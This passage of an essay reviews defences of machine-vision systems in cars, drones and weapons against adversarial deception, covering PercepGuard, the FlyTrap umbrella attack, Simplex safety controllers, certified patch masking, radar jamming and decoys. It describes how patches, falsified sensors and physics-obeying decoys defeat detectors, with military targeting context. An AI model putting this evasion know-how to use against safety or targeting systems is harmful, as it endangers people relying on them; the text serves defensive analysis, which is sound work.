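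PercepGuard is only partly a fixed rule, because a small neural network learns from recorded drives how each type of object moves. It caught nearly all attacks that weren't designed to evade it, with false alarms on about 5 percent of normal objects. Against attackers who adapted to it and used the largest patches, it caught 86 percent. Adding the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object raised this to 99 percent, though on simulated drives instead of real ones. Detection fell to 85 percent when the attackers could also falsify the car's speed sensor, and to 73 percent when they could falsify both the speed sensor and the lidar. When they could falsify only the lidar, it was 98 percent. The speed sensor probably helped so much because a patch on another vehicle cannot affect it.

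Later tests were less favourable. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposed a rival defence, reported an F1 score of 0.781 for PercepGuard on 147 attack sequences. This score accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), PercepGuard detected only 4 of 400 attacks. These attacks shifted the boxes slightly without changing the labels. PercepGuard was not designed to catch such attacks, but an opponent has no reason to avoid them.

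In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked drones that follow a person by camera. Such drones commonly keep their distance by a fixed rule. If the box that the tracking model draws around the person shrinks, the drone treats the person as getting farther away and moves closer. A pattern printed on an umbrella made the model shrink the box, so the drone approached. The attack also worked on three commercial drones in some flights. The detector PercepGuard flagged 2.8 percent of the attacks, which is below its usual false-alarm rate.

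*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) describes a check on the parts of an object and reports that adaptive attacks against it needed changes 30 times stronger than before. When Xie and colleagues designed their pattern to evade the check, it raised an alarm in 52 percent of cases. It also raised an alarm for 66 percent of ordinary umbrellas, so an operator could not tell from the alarm which umbrella was the attack. A rangefinder on the drone would probably have exposed the deception, because the rule applied sound geometry to a false measurement.

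Checks also need outputs to compare. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a printed stop sign that fooled an object detector at 20 and 25 metres. The sign did not fool a second model that outlined objects, and the mismatch between the two models' outputs exposed the attack. *AD²* (2026) notes that driving systems built as a single model from sensor to steering don't provide the boxes or class scores that many such checks use.

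### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

The computer scientist Lui Sha described an arrangement called Simplex in 2001. A complex, high-performing controller normally runs the machine. When the machine gets close to danger, a monitor hands control to a simple controller that engineers have verified. Engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each use, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex as a complement to testing where engineers cannot fully verify a learned system.

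Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, applied the idea to obstacle detection in self-driving cars. They reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, and in each the software had missed or ignored an obstacle. Their safety layer detects obstacles but doesn't identify them, because a car can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is. It goes up each vertical column of lidar points and calculates the slope from one point to the next. The slope is near zero on a flat road and near 90 degrees on the back of a truck, so a jump of more than 10 degrees marks an obstacle. If the learned detector has missed an obstacle that the car might hit, the safety layer brakes.

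Because every step is geometry, engineers can calculate the lowest obstacle that the program will always find at a given distance. This gives a maximum safe speed:

$$v = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL,$$

where $a$ is the braking deceleration, $L$ the computing delay and $D$ the distance available for stopping. In the simulation, $a$ was 7.5 metres per second squared, $L$ was a hundredth of a second and $D$ was about 21 metres, so the safe speed was 17.7 metres per second, or 64 km/h. Below it, the safety layer did as well as a car that braked from the start of the run. Above it, there were more collisions.

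The speed limit has to fall in bad weather. Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb is that haze cuts lidar range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The simulated lidar reaches 100 metres in clear air, so the safe speed would be about 44 km/h in haze and 13 km/h in dense fog.

Bansal and colleagues also tested the program on recorded drives in clear weather, with 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels in the data and ten to a vehicle that the program had split in two, which left no real misses. This result is weaker than 7,565 separate successes would be, because the researchers were judging their own system and the total counts the same vehicle at successive moments.

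The guarantee covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away. It depends on the laser pulses coming back, so it excludes highly absorbent, reflective or transparent surfaces. It also excludes attacks that create false lidar points. The car's only response is a full stop. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Synergistic Simplex* that this caution can greatly reduce performance even when the learned detector is working. Their newer design first sends the safety limits to the learned planner so that it can propose another route. It also lets the safety layer use learned lane detection, as long as lane detection and obstacle detection are independent.

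Simplex works best where the machine has a safe action to fall back on. A car can stop, and a strike drone can break off its attack, though it then fails to hit its target. An air-defence battery facing a missile has no such option, because holding fire may be as deadly as shooting at the wrong aircraft.

### Proving that a small patch cannot work

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the model's answer for a particular picture, whatever the patch's pattern or position. The model is still learned, but the guarantee comes from fixed steps around it. PatchCleanser (2022), a widely used method, blanks out parts of the picture with square masks. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) used 36 overlapping masks, arranged so that at least one completely covers the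 patch wherever it is.

To certify a picture, the program runs the model on the clean version with each mask alone and with every pair of masks, 666 versions in all. If the model is right every time, no patch of that size can succeed. The mask that covers the patch removes it, so the model gives the right answer whatever second mask the program adds. If another mask leaves the patch visible and the model gives a wrong answer, adding the covering mask restores the right one. The right answer is therefore the only one that holds under every second mask, and the program returns it.

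The table gives the results in percent. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, measured both ImageNet rows.

| Defence and test | Patch, share of picture | Clean accuracy without defence | Clean accuracy with defence | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, ImageNet | 2 | 84.8 | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| CertMask, ImageNet | 2 | 84.8 | 84.5 | 75.5 |
| PatchCleanser, traffic signs, normal training | 2.4 | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 |
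| PatchCleanser, traffic signs, training on masked pictures | 2.4 | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 |

Traffic signs are hard to certify because a mask in the middle hides the number. On a smaller network with normal training, the method certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs. Training on masked pictures helped a great deal but lowered accuracy on clean pictures. The method also needs up to 666 model runs per picture, or nearly 20,000 a second for video at 30 frames a second.

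CertMask has the highest figure, but its guarantee looks weaker than PatchCleanser's. It applies one mask at a time, and the masks are arranged so that exactly six cover any patch. When the answers disagree, it returns an answer that appears exactly six times or, if there is none, the majority answer. But a mask that covers only part of the patch may also restore the right answer, which would then appear more than six times, and a wrong answer could win the majority. A single round of masks guarantees that a patch cannot produce a unanimous wrong answer, so the 75.5 percent is safer to read as a rate for detecting patches than for recovering the right answer.

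Detecting a patch attack is an easier goal. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that warns if the model's answer changes, or its confidence is low, on any masked version of the image. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2 percent of the image, certified accuracy came within 0.1 percentage points of clean accuracy, compared with a gap of 9.1 points for the best earlier method. However, the method gives more warnings about harmless images, and somebody has to deal with each one.

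These certificates apply to clean pictures that developers test in advance. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that earlier masking methods can never certify a picture whose patch has already fooled the model, even when they correct the answer. These methods therefore would not show which of a drone's answers in flight are reliable. The paper's new method can certify such pictures, but it reached only 35.1 percent on ImageNet with patches 16 pixels wide.

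Most of this work concerns classifying images, but armies more often want to find deliberately hidden objects. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes a certified method for that task, ObjectSeeker, which improved on earlier ones by 10 to 40 percentage points and lost about 1 percent of clean performance.

The limit on patch size is a serious problem in war. If a truck fills a fifth of the picture, a patch covering 2 percent of the picture covers a tenth of the truck. The zebra stripes on Russian trucks cover the whole vehicle, so none of these guarantees would apply to them.

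### Decoys that obey physics

The history of radar is a good reason not to expect too much from fixed rules. For decades, engineers wrote every filter, gate and threshold in radar processing themselves, and jammers still found ways around them. Zhang and colleagues use the radio and radar contest of the Second World War as their precedent for fragile military AI, although none of the devices in it used machine learning.

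Jammers succeeded because their false echoes obeyed physics. If a jammer increases its delay by one microsecond every second, the false target recedes at 150 metres per second, an ordinary speed for an aircraft. The radar can check that speed against the Doppler shift, which should be 10 kilohertz at a wavelength of 3 centimetres. But a digital-memory jammer can shift the frequency of its copied signal by exactly that amount. Each new test removes the false targets that fail it while also giving the jammer's designer a precise specification to meet.

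Physical tests can rule out impossible objects, but they can miss decoys, which are physically possible. An inflatable tank passes a size test because its maker copied the size of a real tank, and it passes a speed test because real tanks often stand still too.

Hand-written descriptions of an object's appearance can be easier still to defeat. Paul Viola and Michael Jones's 2001 face detector used contrasts between light and dark rectangles. People had designed the set of rectangles, and training selected the useful ones, such as a dark band across the eyes above lighter cheeks. In 2010 the artist Adam Harvey defeated the detector with make-up and hairstyles that broke up those contrasts. He could work out from the published method which parts of the face to change.

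A rule that rejects detections also gives the opponent a new way to hide. If a drone ignores anything longer than 12 metres, a truck can tow a light frame to look longer than that.

### Faults that engineers can list

Explicit rules still have an advantage over learned models, because people can read them, list the conditions in which they fail and test each one. Nobody can write such a list for a network with millions of parameters. Bansal and colleagues, for example, could name absorbent surfaces and false lidar points as dangers before anyone attacked their system.

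In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing two airmen. Britain's defence ministry reported in 2004 that Patriot recognised radar-homing missiles by fixed criteria for how they fly, and that these were broad enough to include the Tornado's flight path. The hand-written criteria therefore contributed to the deaths, but investigators could read them, see why the aircraft had met them and recommend narrower ones based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

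Rules can also limit the damage when recognition fails. A tracking gate limits how far one false report can move a track. A fixed boundary on where a drone may attack would protect every bus outside it, while a size test would not distinguish a bus from a military truck of about the same length. The boundary works only if the drone knows its own position, so the drone needs navigation that an opponent cannot easily falsify.

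### What the opponent would have to replace

The three designs differ in how much of an opponent's existing deception they defeat:

| Design | What stops working | What the opponent can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of size, speed and predicted position | Patterns that produce impossible objects or sudden jumps | Patterns that produce small, steady errors, or decoys of the right size |
| Geometric detector that can override the model | Most paint and printed patches | False lidar points or highly absorbent surfaces |
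| Certified masking | Patches up to the chosen size | A larger patch, or paint over the whole vehicle |

Only the geometric detector comes close to offering a way out of the contest. Ordinary paint hardly changes where a laser pulse hits a truck, so an opponent needs lasers or special materials to counter it. But the detector detects only that an object is there, which is enough to avoid a collision but not to choose a target. The lidar's pulses may also reveal the drone.

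Certified masking is another step in the countermeasure cycle, because the opponent can respond by adding more paint. Physical tests do somewhat better because they make calculated patterns less useful, but many armies already stock decoys that pass them.

A decoy already needs a heater to fool a thermal camera. Physical tests would make it more expensive, because it would sometimes have to move as well. The contest would then depend heavily on prices. For example, a heated, towed dummy that cost $5,000 would be worth losing to a missile worth several hundred thousand dollars, but not to a drone worth $500.
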